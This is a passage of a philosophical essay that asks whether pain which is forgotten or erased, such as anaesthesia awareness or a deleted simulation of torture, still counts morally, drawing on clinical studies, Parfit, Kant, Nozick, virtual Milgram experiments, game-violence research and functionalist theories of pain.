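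All these figures leave out patients who woke and forgot. To find them, an anaesthetist has to ask during the operation, when a paralysed patient cannot answer. The isolated forearm technique lets patients respond by squeezing a hand. Before giving the paralysing drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm to keep the drug out of the forearm. *General Anesthesia*, a review of what anaesthesia can teach about consciousness, cites a study in which 5% of patients responded just after a breathing tube went into the windpipe, with a higher rate among younger people. Patients rarely recall such episodes afterwards. In a 2017 study of 260 patients by Robert Sanders and colleagues, twelve responded, and five of the twelve signalled with a second squeeze that they were in pain. A 2023 international study of adults aged 18 to 40, by Richard Lennertz and colleagues, found a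 response rate of 11%.

At face value, the 5% of patients who respond are 25 to 50 times as common as Shepherd's one or two in a thousand who remember. But the 5% may not be a count of people in pain. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, points out that patients in forearm studies move their free hand when told to but rarely use it to raise the alarm. By contrast, lightly anaesthetised patients who have had no paralysing drug jerk or grimace when the surgeon cuts, but in two studies with 300 patients in total, none moved on command.

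Pandit proposes that paralysis itself rouses the brain. When the brain sends a signal to move, it keeps a copy and compares it with what the body does. A paralysed patient doesn't move, and the mismatch wakes the cortex. A patient with one free forearm would be in an intermediate state, roused enough to follow instructions but seldom distressed. Pandit takes no position on whether the squeeze is a sign of consciousness. His account doesn't explain away the five patients who signalled pain, although they too were answering a question. It is reasonable to conclude that some patients feel pain during surgery and forget it, and that nobody knows how many.

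Pandit also reports results from the fifth National Audit Project, a large British study of accidental awareness under anaesthesia. Patients reported awareness after about one in 8,000 anaesthetics with a paralysing drug and one in 136,000 without. Lasting psychological trauma occurred only among those who had received the drug, and being unable to move distressed them more than pain did. They recognised pain, but the paralysis was new to them and felt like being entombed. In these patients, the size of *f* was therefore a poor guide to how much pain they had felt.

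### Parfit's operation

Philosophers usually discuss forgotten pain using an imaginary hospital. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a patient who needs a safe but very painful operation and cannot have an anaesthetic because he has to cooperate with the surgeon. Afterwards the hospital gives every patient a drug that removes the memory of the last few hours. The patient wakes up and asks the nurse when his operation will be. She knows that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today, but she doesn't know which. While she goes to check, he hopes that he has already had the ten-hour operation.

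Most people share this hope. Forgetting doesn't explain it, because the patient will forget today's hour of pain as well. If forgetting made pain harmless, he would have no reason to fear this afternoon or to care what the nurse found out.

Suppose each hour of surgery has a badness of 100 while it lasts and the drug removes every later effect. On the experience-based view, yesterday's ten-hour operation has a badness of 1,000 and today's one-hour operation has a badness of 100. On the other two views, both have a badness of 0. Neither result would lead us to expect the patient to hope for yesterday's operation. A defender of the experience-based view can explain the hope by adding that people mind their own pain much less once it is over, however bad it was. Defenders of the other two views have to explain why the patient minds the coming hour at all. They can point to his dread, which is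 unpleasant now, but on their views there is nothing in the coming hour for him to dread.

Parfit gives a second version that separates the two attitudes. The patient receives no amnestic and remembers suffering for a long time yesterday, but not how long. Either he had five hours of pain and is finished, or he had two hours and has one more to come. He again hopes for the larger amount of pain, provided it is all in the past. Since he remembers suffering either way, amnesia cannot explain his preference. Parfit included amnesia in the original case to make the comparison between past and future pain fair. A patient facing an operation has only a belief about his future pain and an ability to imagine it, and amnesia puts him in the same position with his past pain.

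The preference also disappears if the patient chooses earlier. If the hospital asks him on Monday whether he would like ten hours of surgery on Tuesday or one hour on Wednesday, with the same drug after either, he will choose the one hour. On Wednesday morning he might well wish he had chosen the ten hours, because they would already be over, but few people would say that his choice on Monday was a mistake.

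Parfit was asking whether it is rational to care less about something merely because of when it happens. He calls the attitude in the hospital case a bias towards the future. He argues that our inability to change the past doesn't fully explain this bias, because a prisoner who knows he will be tortured this afternoon, and cannot prevent it, does not feel as though the torture were already over. *Parfit on Pains, Pleasures, and the Time of Their Occurrence* (2002) describes the bias as a strong wish for pains to be in our past and pleasures to be in our future. But someone can prefer a holiday ahead of her to one behind her without thinking that last year's holiday was worthless.

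Parfit mentions writers who think a person need not worry about future suffering if she will have no memories of her life during it and no memories of it afterwards. He calls this a double dose of amnesia and considers the claim controversial. It would not apply to his patient anyway, who keeps all his memories during the operation and loses them only later. Parfit argues here and in *Rationality and Time*, an article from the same year, that later forgetting alone does not make pain a matter of indifference, since people about to die still have reason to fear a painful death.

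A blogger at Conscious Entities (2013) describes a friend who, like the sceptic in the online thread, says that a forgotten pain leaves no difference for him to worry about. The friend grants that he would have minded at the time, but insists that the question is whether he should mind now. This position is compatible with the experience-based view, which concerns how bad the pain was, not how much anyone should worry about it later. The blogger fears that rejecting his friend's view would oblige him to worry about all the pains he may have forgotten. It wouldn't, since a pain can have been bad even if worrying about it now is pointless.

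The doctor who treated Marks went further and denied that the pain had happened at all. When Marks objected that the dead remember nothing either, the doctor replied that only a living person can remember or fail to remember something. This answers the objection but has an odd result. If a sedated patient cries out during an injection and lives, she will fail to remember the pain, so by the doctor's rule it didn't happen. If she dies on the table an hour later, the rule no longer applies, and presumably the pain did happen.

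### Does an amnestic undo the harm?

An anaesthetist who notices during an operation that the patient is awake and in pain can deepen the anaesthesia and sometimes also give a drug that stops the patient from remembering it. In 2014 the philosopher Walter Glannon argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that she may give the drug without the patient's consent if it is safe, because the memory can cause post-traumatic stress disorder and she cannot usefully consult the patient at that moment.

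Glannon argues that people have an interest in avoiding pain and an interest in avoiding the memory of it, so either can harm them. If the drug makes a patient forget, she is still harmed while she feels the pain, but not afterwards. In the formulas, the drug lowers *f* and leaves *e* unchanged, which is the experience-based view. Glannon also thinks it would be wrong to tell people before major surgery that any pain would not be bad for them because they would forget it. Some of his reasons are practical, for instance that nobody could predict whether they would forget.

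He also makes a point that complicates the use of sedated patients as a test. Pain is terrible partly because we expect more of it, and expecting more depends on remembering what has just happened. A drug that blocks memory during the procedure might therefore prevent some suffering as well as the memory of it. Dennett's amnestic cannot prevent this suffering, because it does nothing until the operation is over. A sedated patient who forgets each minute before the next begins is closer to Parfit's double dose. If her pain seems less serious than that of the curare patients, that may be because *e* really is smaller.

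Julian Savulescu, one of the journal's editors, raised the more radical possibility in his comments on the debate that if forgotten pain is significantly better than future pain, amnesia might be preferable to anaesthesia for patients for whom anaesthesia is risky. He did not endorse this, and he doubted that one could simply leave the decision to patients, who may never have had such an experience or may not remember it. But a patient who is still deciding has the pain ahead of her, even though she will later forget it, so comparing forgotten pain with future pain doesn't help her choose. She is like Parfit's patient whose operation is this afternoon, and most people would be worried in his place. Amnesia might still be the better choice if anaesthesia were likely to kill her, but she would then be enduring an hour of agony in order to survive.

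The anaesthetist Andrew Davidson replied in *Fiddling with memory* (2014) that much of this already happens. As Salis and Brenna report his argument, infants and people with dementia live with something like a perfect amnestic because they cannot form long-term memories. He also argued that the use of conscious sedation shows that doctors accept some pain as long as the patient will not remember it. Salis and Brenna add the case of H.M., who lost the ability to form lasting memories after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. His case is a problem for the view that forgetting makes pain unimportant, because it would have been monstrous for a dentist to drill his teeth without anaesthetic on the ground that he would not remember it.

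Shepherd suggests warning patients beforehand that they might wake and telling them what it would be like, so that those who do wake don't take it for a catastrophe. He cites evidence from childbirth, where women's expectations and sense of control affect how often they develop post-traumatic stress disorder. This evidence is indirect, as he admits, since a woman in labour can move, speak and ask for help. His other example is intensive care, where staff and relatives sometimes keep a diary for the patient. Patients who receive these diaries develop the disorder less often, and the researchers who studied them think the diaries work partly by filling gaps in memory. So helping a person remember more of an ordeal can sometimes reduce its harmful effects, which means *f* can fall while *r* rises.

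Salis and Brenna ask what doctors must believe if they are willing to sedate someone without fully relieving the pain. They divide pain into two kinds. Analgesics treat phenomenal pain, which is the immediate bodily sensation. Amnestics treat abstract pain, which is everything else, such as the memory, the distress at recalling it and the later avoidance of needles or hospitals. They find a widespread but seldom acknowledged belief in clinical practice that even brief pain can have lasting consequences through memory.

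Such a belief is not evidence for the effects-only view, because all three views count lasting consequences. To distinguish them, we would need to know whether doctors would still leave the pain untreated if they could relieve it without side effects. At present they cannot, because opioids can cause nausea, dependence and dangerously slow breathing, whereas amnestics tend to have a wider margin between a useful dose and a harmful one. A doctor who thinks every minute of pain is bad might still accept five bad minutes during an endoscopy to avoid the risks of opioids.

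Salis and Brenna lean towards the effects-only view in parts of their account. They define harm as a lasting fall in someone's wellbeing below what a rational person could find acceptable, and they suggest that doctors could in theory treat the body's reactions to pain one by one, using beta-blockers for blood pressure and insulin for blood sugar. A patient might then feel pain that caused no direct harm. This is nearly true by definition, since "lasting" already excludes an agony that ends without consequences. But they also write that once doctors have prevented the physical damage, reducing the pain further is "a purely ethical imperative", and they hold that doctors must relieve foreseeable severe pain with whatever means they have.

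### What memory misses

Even patients who remember a procedure may give a misleading account of how much it hurt. In 2003 Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman published a randomised trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for a short while at the end, without moving it. This added a period of discomfort that was milder than what came before. Yet these patients later rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the others did, on average 4.4 against 4.9 on a ten-point scale, and they were slightly more likely to return for another colonoscopy over the following years.

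The added minutes increased *e* and made the memory better. On the effects-only view, the extra discomfort itself does not count against them, so a doctor should add them whenever the better memory is worth the time. Someone who holds the experience-based view might also add them, because a later screening can catch a cancer and the extra discomfort is slight. People who hold the two views would disagree about a more extreme case, in which the only way to produce a pleasant memory was to follow an hour of severe pain with several hours of moderate pain.

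A smaller trial with sedated patients suggests that satisfaction ratings can also fail to reflect what happened during a procedure. In *Adequacy of Anesthesia Guidance for Colonoscopy Procedures*, which covers 158 patients, anaesthetists either followed standard practice or adjusted the drugs using a brain-activity monitor. With the monitor, fewer patients felt pain during the procedure or remembered being awake, but their satisfaction afterwards was no different. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest difference in satisfaction, but a clinic that relied on such ratings would have seen no reason to use the monitor.

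Pain can also have effects without leaving a reportable memory. In 1997, Anna Taddio and colleagues published a study of 87 boys receiving routine vaccinations at four or six months old. Some were uncircumcised. The others had been circumcised as newborns, with either an anaesthetic cream or a placebo, assigned at random. The placebo group reacted most strongly to the needle, followed by the cream group and then the uncircumcised boys. Circumcision itself was not randomly assigned, so differences between the families could explain some of the contrast. Still, the order is consistent with early pain having made the boys more sensitive to later pain. According to Marks, doctors had defended operating on newborns without anaesthesia by saying that the babies would not remember.

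Adults have such traces too. Salis and Brenna note that existing amnestics disrupt conscious memory but may spare implicit memory, which influences thought and behaviour without conscious recall. Untreated pain during surgery also raises blood pressure, blood sugar and the stress hormone cortisol, and can lead to infection, slow healing and chronic pain. Salis and Brenna know of no place where doctors operate with an amnestic but no pain relief, and they think doctors are right not to.

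### From amnesia to deletion

Defenders of the effects-required view can use these traces to answer Dennett's mixture. They can say that the patient's agony matters because it alters her body and perhaps her later behaviour, even though she remembers none of it. Deleting a simulation removes these traces along with the memory, leaving no body to heal badly and no child to flinch at the next needle. The computer has used some electricity, but it would have used as much to calculate the weather, so that is not an effect of the suffering. Someone could therefore hold that forgotten surgical pain counts but the deleted hour does not.

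The reply is weaker once we put numbers into it. Let the patient's agony have *e* = 100, and suppose the traces left after the amnestic give it a reach of *r* = 0.02. If reach is a matter of degree, her agony counts for 2, as much as a brief sting with *e* = 2 that she remembers in full, plus whatever damage the traces do. That is far too little to explain why people find the mixture appalling. If instead any lasting effect is enough for the pain to count in full, the agony counts for 100, which fits their reaction much better. But suppose that after the operation doctors cancel the remaining effects one at a time, as Salis and Brenna imagine, until only slightly raised cortisol is left. The agony still counts for 100. Then a last injection brings the cortisol back to normal and the agony counts for 0, although nothing about the hour on the operating table has changed.

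A defender can accept that consequence, but it would be hard to find a doctor who reasons that way. Once cortisol is back to normal, the patient is in the same position as the biosim whose brain the machine restored. The argument applies to pure sims only if they feel something, and no study of patients can establish that.

Sedation also has a justification that the deleted hour lacks. The endoscopy patient has usually agreed to the procedure, and she accepts a few bad minutes for her own health and to avoid the dangers of stronger drugs. The simulated person agreed to nothing, and deletion leaves her no later life in which to benefit. Even if doctors are right to let some patients feel pain that they will forget, the same reasons would not excuse the torture.

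## Does cruelty in a simulation change how people act outside it?

Torturing a simulated person may affect the torturer, or anyone who watched, even after the run is deleted and the victim's memories are gone. For example, an evening of tormenting simulated people might make a man harsher with his children the next morning. Someone who holds the effects-only view could say that simulated torture is wrong because of such effects. Immanuel Kant made a similar argument about animals.

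### Kant on cruelty to animals

In the *Lectures on Ethics*, which survive as his students' notes, Kant claims that people have no direct duties to animals, because animals are not self-conscious and exist only as means to human ends. In Kant's view, a man who shoots his dog when it is too old to work violates no duty to the dog. But the man damages his own humanity, which he ought to show other people, since "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Kant gives little evidence for this. He cites William Hogarth's engravings of 1751, in which a child who pinches the tails of dogs and cats grows up to run over a child with his cart and finally commits murder. He also mentions that butchers and doctors in England did not sit on juries, because being used to the sight of death had hardened them.

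*Fellow Creatures* (Korsgaard, 2004) quotes Kant's claim in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that cruelty to animals dulls a person's shared feeling of the animals' suffering, and that this gradually uproots a natural disposition that helps people treat each other well.

The argument can be transferred to simulated beings as follows:

1. Some simulated beings cry out, plead and flinch much as people do.
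2. To be cruel to such a being, a person has to override the sympathy that these signs arouse.
3. Overriding sympathy again and again weakens it.
4. People with weaker sympathy treat others worse.
5. People owe it to each other not to make themselves worse in this way.
6. So people owe it to each other not to be cruel to such simulated beings.

None of these premises requires the simulated being to feel anything. The first is about how the being behaves, and the rest are about the user and other people.

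Kant would have needed this indirect argument for only some simulated beings. He held that reason, the capacity to govern oneself by principles, makes someone a person, and a pure sim that reasoned as human beings do would seem to have that capacity. Torturing it would then wrong it directly. The indirect argument would cover simulated animals and human figures that merely look rational. Anyone who cites Kant to show that torturing a simulated human matters only because of its effect on the torturer must first show that the simulated human cannot reason.

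### Nozick's objection

The best-known objection comes from *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from Nozick's 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick imagines someone who feels like snapping his fingers to music and knows that, through a strange causal connection, this will kill 10,000 contented cows that nobody owns. Some people would say he shouldn't do it because such acts brutalise a person and make him more likely to kill people. Nozick asks why that should happen. If it is all right to do anything to an animal, then a person who keeps in mind the line between animals and people should be no more dangerous than before. Someone who enjoys hitting a baseball squarely does not become more likely to swing the bat at somebody's head. Nozick also asks whether butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives around.

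He grants that only evidence can settle whether cruelty spills over in this way, but he finds spillover puzzling if the act is harmless in itself. It would seem to rest on a confusion, which people could correct by thinking more clearly, without having to be kind to animals. Fieldhouse (2004) makes a related complaint in *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics*, that Kant wants people to act on an analogy between animals and humans that he considers mistaken, when it would be more consistent to tell them not to make the mistake.

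The objection seems even stronger for simulations, because most people find it easier to tell a figure on a screen from a human than to say how a human differs from a dog.

Nozick also mentions a person who knows he is the last person on earth. He has nobody left to treat badly, so the argument from hardening gives him no reason to spare an animal or a simulated being. The argument also gives no reason against running the deleted hour, since that run is an automatic job nobody watches.

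### Two Kantian replies

A Kantian can reply that sympathy is a reaction, not a belief about who has moral status. People wince at a howl before considering what made it, and they may keep wincing after deciding that whatever made it has no moral status. Someone who keeps hurting a dog has to suppress this reaction, which gets easier with practice. Hitting a baseball gives no such practice because a baseball doesn't arouse sympathy. So a person could clearly distinguish animals from people and still become more callous.

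This answers Nozick's puzzle but raises another. If the dog's suffering is real enough for people to share, it is strange that the suffering should matter only because it exercises their sympathy. For this reason, Cholbi, in *A direct Kantian duty to animals*, finds Kant's position hard to accept. The position forbids much of what it should, but because it holds that cruelty wrongs the people who commit it, not the animals.

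Korsgaard revises Kant's theory so that people owe duties to animals. Kant argued that only beings who can help make the moral law can obligate others. Korsgaard answers that a law can protect those who had no part in making it. If only men could vote, and they passed a law guaranteeing free speech to everyone, a woman could still appeal to that law against a man who tried to silence her.

The argument therefore depends on who is covered by the laws that people make for themselves. Korsgaard argues that when people demand not to be tortured, they are defending their autonomy but also speaking as animals, which experience what is good or bad for them, pursue the good, and therefore matter to themselves. She asks anyone who would limit the law to rational beings a question that the philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested to her: if you were about to lose your reason, and could decide now whether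 you would be tortured afterwards, could you really say that it wouldn't matter?

Korsgaard's view explains why cruelty to animals can spill over to people. A man who learns to ignore a dog's pain is learning to ignore the same kind of reason he has for not hurting people. But on her view, this spillover isn't what makes his cruelty wrong. By the same reasoning, whether cruelty wrongs a simulated mind depends on whether that mind experiences and pursues a good of its own. If the victim of the deleted hour does, torturing her wrongs her, whatever the effect on the torturer. Korsgaard does not discuss simulated minds. In a note, she admits to being tempted by the idea that people have duties even to plants and machines, but she does not insist on it.

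### Shocking a virtual person

The first Kantian reply depends on people feeling sympathy for something even when they know it can't be hurt. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) tested something close to this in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*. In Milgram's studies in the 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the stranger was an actor, but the volunteers didn't know this. In one condition, 65% of the volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

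Slater and colleagues replaced the stranger with a computer-generated woman, the Learner, and told all 34 participants that neither she nor the shocks were real. Each participant sat in a room with images projected on three walls and the floor, next to the experimenter and in front of a shock machine. The Learner gave 20 wrong answers. For 23 participants she was visible and audible. She showed more and more discomfort, protested that she had never agreed to this, and slumped forward at the second-to-last shock. The other 11 saw and heard her only during a short introduction, then read her answers as text, with no protests.

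| | Learner seen and heard | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 11 |
| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 | 11 |
| Wanted to stop at some point | 12 | 1 |
| Average heart rate at rest | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| Average heart rate early in the test | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Average heart rate late in the test | 78.0 | 78.7 |

Everyone who wanted to stop said it was because they had bad feelings about what was happening. Five of the twelve in the first group said they knew Milgram's work well, which may have influenced them, although the effect was not statistically significant. Two participants later admitted they had stressed the correct answers while reading out the words to help the Learner.

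These results are a good answer to Nozick, because the participants knew that the Learner was virtual and many of them were still distressed. The results don't show that anyone became more callous. Heart rates in the first group were still rising at the end, whereas one would expect them to fall if sympathy were wearing out, although about ten minutes may be too short for that. But 17 of the 23 continued to the last shock, so several must have overridden a wish to stop, which is the kind of practice that worried Kant. To find out whether this harmed them, researchers would have to observe how they treated real people in the following weeks, and Slater and colleagues measured only reactions to the session itself. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, later ran another virtual version with 40 people, but they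 also asked how participants respond to the Learner's plight.

### Violent games and later aggression

In longitudinal studies of violent video games, researchers measure how much violent play young people report and how aggressively they behave months or years later, usually allowing for how aggressive they were at the start. Prescott and colleagues combined such studies in a 2018 meta-analysis. After controlling for other influences, they found an effect of 0.078, which they considered meaningful.

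In *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play* (2020), Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson repeated the analysis with 28 samples and about 21,000 young people, and got a figure of 0.059 (95% confidence interval 0.034 to 0.084). If aggression follows a bell curve, a teenager of average aggressiveness who played one standard deviation more than average would end up at about the 52nd percentile for aggression instead of the 50th. With Prescott and colleagues' figure, it would be the 53rd.

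The two estimates are close, and the dispute is mostly about how to interpret such a small effect. Drummond and colleagues decided in advance to treat anything below 0.10 as too small to support a meaningful link, reasoning that flaws in the studies could easily produce effects of that size. They admit that this threshold is controversial. One of their reviewers wanted it at about 0.04 and another at about 0.2, and their own result would support a meaningful link only under the lower of these two thresholds.

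Drummond and colleagues also checked whether flawed methods were inflating the effect. In an exploratory analysis, the effect was 0.012, statistically indistinguishable from zero, among studies that followed more of a list of good practices, such as using standard measures of aggression and independent ratings of how violent the games were. The effect was 0.114 in studies that cited no research against their own hypothesis, compared with 0.032 in the others. Effects were also slightly smaller in longer studies, although they should have been larger if playing gradually hardened people. Drummond and colleagues also say that Prescott and colleagues missed several studies and reported some effects as larger than the original papers did.

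Other researchers remain convinced that the effect is real. *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* cites longitudinal studies that found a link after allowing for initial aggressiveness, and experiments that point to a causal effect. It concedes that the typical effect "is not large" but argues, reasonably, that some studies will therefore fail to detect it.

Kant was concerned with the loss of sympathy more than with aggression. A person who lost sympathy might never hit anybody but still walk past people who need help. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, came closer to testing his claim by measuring empathy, among other things, before and after a long period of violent play. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* lists their study among those that found no significant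 effect.

Habitual players often believe that violent games work off their aggression, but the same article suggests that they mistake a better mood for a drop in aggressive feelings. If the players were right, *f* would be negative, and on the effects-only view they would have reason to simulate cruelty. The philosopher Morgan Luck has pointed out that an argument from effects can also support simulating a crime, since not simulating it might be wrong if the simulation were the only thing that kept someone from committing it.

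Game violence is also an imperfect proxy for cruelty to a simulated mind. Tillson (2018) observes in *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* that violence isn't always wrong, and that a player may witness violence in a game without committing it. More importantly, hardly anyone who shoots a game character thinks it feels pain. Torturing an emulated brain that one believed to be conscious might change a person's character much more. But that greater effect would come from the belief, so it would be just as large if the belief were false.

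### When the user suffers

Another reason to be careful about applying the game studies to more realistic simulations is that people may be more likely to treat those simulations as real. Ramirez (2020), in *How to (dis)solve the Gamer's Dilemma*, calls an experience virtually real if the person having it treats it as real at the time. He thinks two features of a simulation make this more likely. Perspectival fidelity is how closely it matches the user's own point of view, for example by filling the whole field of vision and leaving out background music. Context-realism is how closely the simulated world follows the rules the user takes the real world to follow, including whether its inhabitants react sensibly to what happens to them.

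The *Grand Theft Auto* games usually score low on both. The player looks down from about ten feet above a character who survives being shot, and passers-by hardly react. Players kill many people in these games without being much troubled. But a mission in the fifth game in which the player tortures a man for information caused controversy. The camera moves in, the ammunition and health displays disappear, and the player pulls out a tooth by turning a joystick in a circle while the victim screams and begs. Ramirez thinks the realistic design explains the outcry. It probably contributed, but people may also object more to torture than to shooting, however a game presents them.

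Ramirez derives his Equivalence Principle from cases like this. If it would be wrong to put someone through an experience, it would also be wrong to put them through a virtually real version of it. The principle protects the user, a biosim whose distress nobody doubts. Ramirez says that reasons based on harm to the victim will seldom carry over to the virtual version, unless the victim is another player or an artificial person.

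The user's distress and its after-effects need to be counted separately. Suppose a virtually real torture scene gives a user an hour of distress with *e* = 10, which she remembers in full, and a few bad nights with *f* = 3. The harm to her is 13 on both the experience-based and effects-required views, but 3 on the effects-only view. Any cruelty she later shows to other people is a further harm, and so is the victim's pain, if there is any.

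A user's distress is also a poor guide to how far the simulation has hardened her, since a user who comes out of it shaking still has her sympathy. Kant would worry about the user who enjoys every minute, but that user may not suffer at all, so the Equivalence Principle gives little reason to protect him. More realistic simulations could therefore harden people faster, because they require users to override more sympathy, or they could put people off cruelty permanently. We can't tell which from the game studies, since most games are not virtually real.

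### How much the argument supports

If the effect on users is as small as the longitudinal studies suggest, hardening gives people only a weak reason not to be cruel in simulations. That reason could still be enough to make cruelty for fun wrong when the user could just as easily do something else, but it would be easily outweighed. Kant condemned cruelty to animals for sport but thought that vivisectionists could justify theirs, because people must regard animals as their instruments. An agency that tortured simulated people for research could offer the same justification if it regarded them as instruments.

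Suppose a man spends an hour torturing a simulated person whose agony has *e* = 100, and this hardens him so that he later causes other people harm of *f* = 2. On the experience-based view, the total harm is 102. On the effects-only view, it is 2, and it would still be 2 if he had tortured a puppet that screamed just as convincingly but felt nothing. Someone unsure whether simulated minds are conscious might welcome the effects-only argument, because it gives a reason for restraint whether or not they are. But that reason would be no stronger if we learned that the victim was in agony.

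The effects-required view does distinguish the two cases, but in an odd way. If the victim's pain causes her screams, and her screams harden the man, then her pain has an effect outside the simulation and begins to count. If he had started the program and left the room, her pain might have had no such effect, in which case the view would make it count for more because he stayed to listen.

Someone can object to simulated cruelty without appealing to its effects or to the victim's suffering. Tillson argues that simulating wrongdoing is disrespectful, and that this is always some reason against it, even for the last person on earth or someone with perfect self-control. His argument explains what could be wrong with simulated cruelty that doesn't make anyone crueler outside the simulation. But he also applies it to killing fictional aliens and zombies, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone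 feels pain.

The argument from hardening depends on how the victim appears to the user. In Slater and colleagues' experiment, only one of the 11 participants who communicated with the Learner through text ever wanted to stop. The missing face and voice may not fully explain this, because the Learner also made no protests in that condition. A conscious mind whose only output was a column of numbers could be in agony without arousing any sympathy for the user to override. The argument would then give the user less reason to stop than if he were hurting the puppet.

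## Could an experience that affects nothing be an experience at all?

Someone who dismisses the erased hour does not have to say that real agony can count for nothing. They could argue that without effects there was no agony. Many philosophers hold that a state is pain partly because of what it does, so a state that did nothing might not be pain at all. Effects would then matter because they help to make something an experience, and *e* would be zero for any episode that had none. The argument runs as follows:

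1. A state is pain only if it has certain effects.
2. The simulated person's states during the deleted hour have no effects.
3. So none of those states is pain.

This is the best case for tying moral weight to effects, because it explains why effects should matter without requiring anyone to be indifferent to suffering. Whether it succeeds depends on which effects premise 1 is about.

### Inside the mind and outside the simulation

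Premise 1 comes from functionalism, the theory that a mental state's causal role (what typically causes it and what it typically causes) makes it the kind of state it is. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide*, describes the simplest version for pain, in which being in pain means being in a state that arises from things like tissue stress and tends to cause wincing, avoidance and the judgement that one is in pain. Either neurons or silicon chips could play this role.

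Suppose that a minute into the torture, the simulated person has her hand in a simulated flame. She tries to pull it away and can think of little else. She remembers the last burn, dreads the next one and begs the torturer to stop. These effects of her pain all occur inside the simulation, most of them inside her mind. They are the effects functionalists are talking about, and the plain version of functionalism doesn't include effects outside the simulation, such as what a programmer remembers a week later.

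Deleting the run prevents later effects, but the dread and the begging have already happened. So if premise 1 is about effects inside the mind, premise 2 is false. If premise 1 is about effects outside the simulation, functionalism gives no reason to believe it. Functionalists have more reason than most people to think that the deleted hour contained pain, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain reproduces the causal roles of the brain's states.

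A defender could reply that pain's role is to link damage in a real body to that body's movements, and that a pure sim has no such body. But a biosim may be in pain while lying still in an undamaged body. Functionalists also say only that pain *tends* to cause wincing, and the patients who had surgery under curare felt the scalpel even though they couldn't wince.

Memory complicates the argument a little. The philosopher David Lewis, who defended a theory close to functionalism, thought part of pain's causal role is to let a person recognise it when it comes again. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) also argues that knowing what an experience is like consists in having abilities of this kind. Someone who has tasted Vegemite can recognise the taste, imagine it and predict whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. A machine that restores a biosim's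 brain takes these abilities away, so on Lewis's account she may no longer know what the torture was like.

It doesn't follow that the torture felt like nothing to her. She had the abilities during the hour, when she recognised the tenth burn as the same sort of thing as the ninth. A person can also know what an experience is like without having had it. On the argument Lewis is answering, "counterfeit traces" of a taste could teach someone what Vegemite is like, and an implanted memory could presumably do the same for torture. The forum commenter who asked how they could have experienced something they can't remember may have confused having an experience with knowing afterwards what it was like.

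### Mad pain

Lewis himself thought that pain could occur without its usual effects. In a 1980 essay, he imagines a man with "mad pain", which turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, but gives him no inclination to make it stop. He also imagines Martians who react to pain much as people do, but whose pain consists in the inflation of cavities in their feet. *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* (Alward, 2004) explains that a functionalist cannot allow for the madman, because his state doesn't play the pain role. Someone who thinks that pain is just the activity of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, cannot allow for the Martians.

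Lewis wanted to allow for both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, he called his theory an identity theory. On this theory, a being is in pain if it is in the state that plays the pain role in the appropriate population. Ideally, that population is ours, the being belongs to it, the being is not exceptional in it, and it is a natural kind such as a species. The Martian meets every condition except the first. The madman is exceptional but meets the other conditions, and he is in pain because his state plays the pain role in other people.

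Schwitzgebel points out an odd consequence. Suppose the madman's state plays the pain role in most people but the hunger role in him and a few others. If he killed everyone outside this group, he would no longer be exceptional, and his pain would turn into hunger, which Schwitzgebel calls "anaesthesia by genocide." An anonymous reader suggested that the dead should still count as part of the population. Schwitzgebel answered that whether the madman is in pain would then depend on distant past events that may have left no trace in his brain.

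Neither outcome of this dispute would show that the deleted hour was painless. If mad pain is possible, a state can be pain without even its usual effects inside the mind, so premise 1 is false. If mad pain is impossible, those inner effects are necessary, but the simulated person has them. Lewis's theory also takes her population into account, and her state plays the same role in her as it does in ordinary people. Whether she is in pain doesn't depend on anything that happens after the run.

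The madman is a poor example of suffering, though, because he doesn't want his pain to stop, and Brady's definition of suffering requires that desire. It is hard to say how bad his pain is, or whether it is bad at all. Effects such as distress and the urge to escape may therefore be part of what makes pain bad, even if they are not part of what makes it pain. If so, they help determine the size of *e*. The torture victim's pain has all these effects before the deletion.

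### Forgotten or never felt

Another argument for premise 1 starts from what happens in a brain over fractions of a second. Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992), in *Time and the observer*, reject the idea that everything comes together in one place in the brain and becomes conscious there. They call this place the Cartesian Theater, after Descartes, who thought that signals from the senses had to reach the pineal gland before a person could be aware of them. On their own theory, the multiple drafts model, different parts of the brain detect shape, colour and movement at different times and keep revising the results. Some of this information dies out without a trace, and some becomes conscious through its influence on later processing, for instance on what the person goes on to say, feel and remember. There is no particular point it has to reach to become conscious.

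If awareness depends on later influence, and a machine removes all of it, perhaps there is no difference between an experience that the victim forgot and one that she never had. Dennett and Kinsbourne deny that difference in some cases. They discuss an experiment by Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau in which a red spot flashes and, 200 milliseconds later, a green spot flashes a short distance away. People report a single spot that moves and turns green halfway, but the brain can't supply the change of colour until the green spot has appeared.

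Dennett and Kinsbourne describe two ways to explain this. In the explanation they call Stalinesque, after Stalin's show trials, the brain holds back the red spot, adds the movement and only then produces a conscious experience. In the one they call Orwellian, after the rewritten archives in *1984*, the person consciously sees two motionless spots, and the brain immediately replaces the memory of them with a memory of one moving spot.

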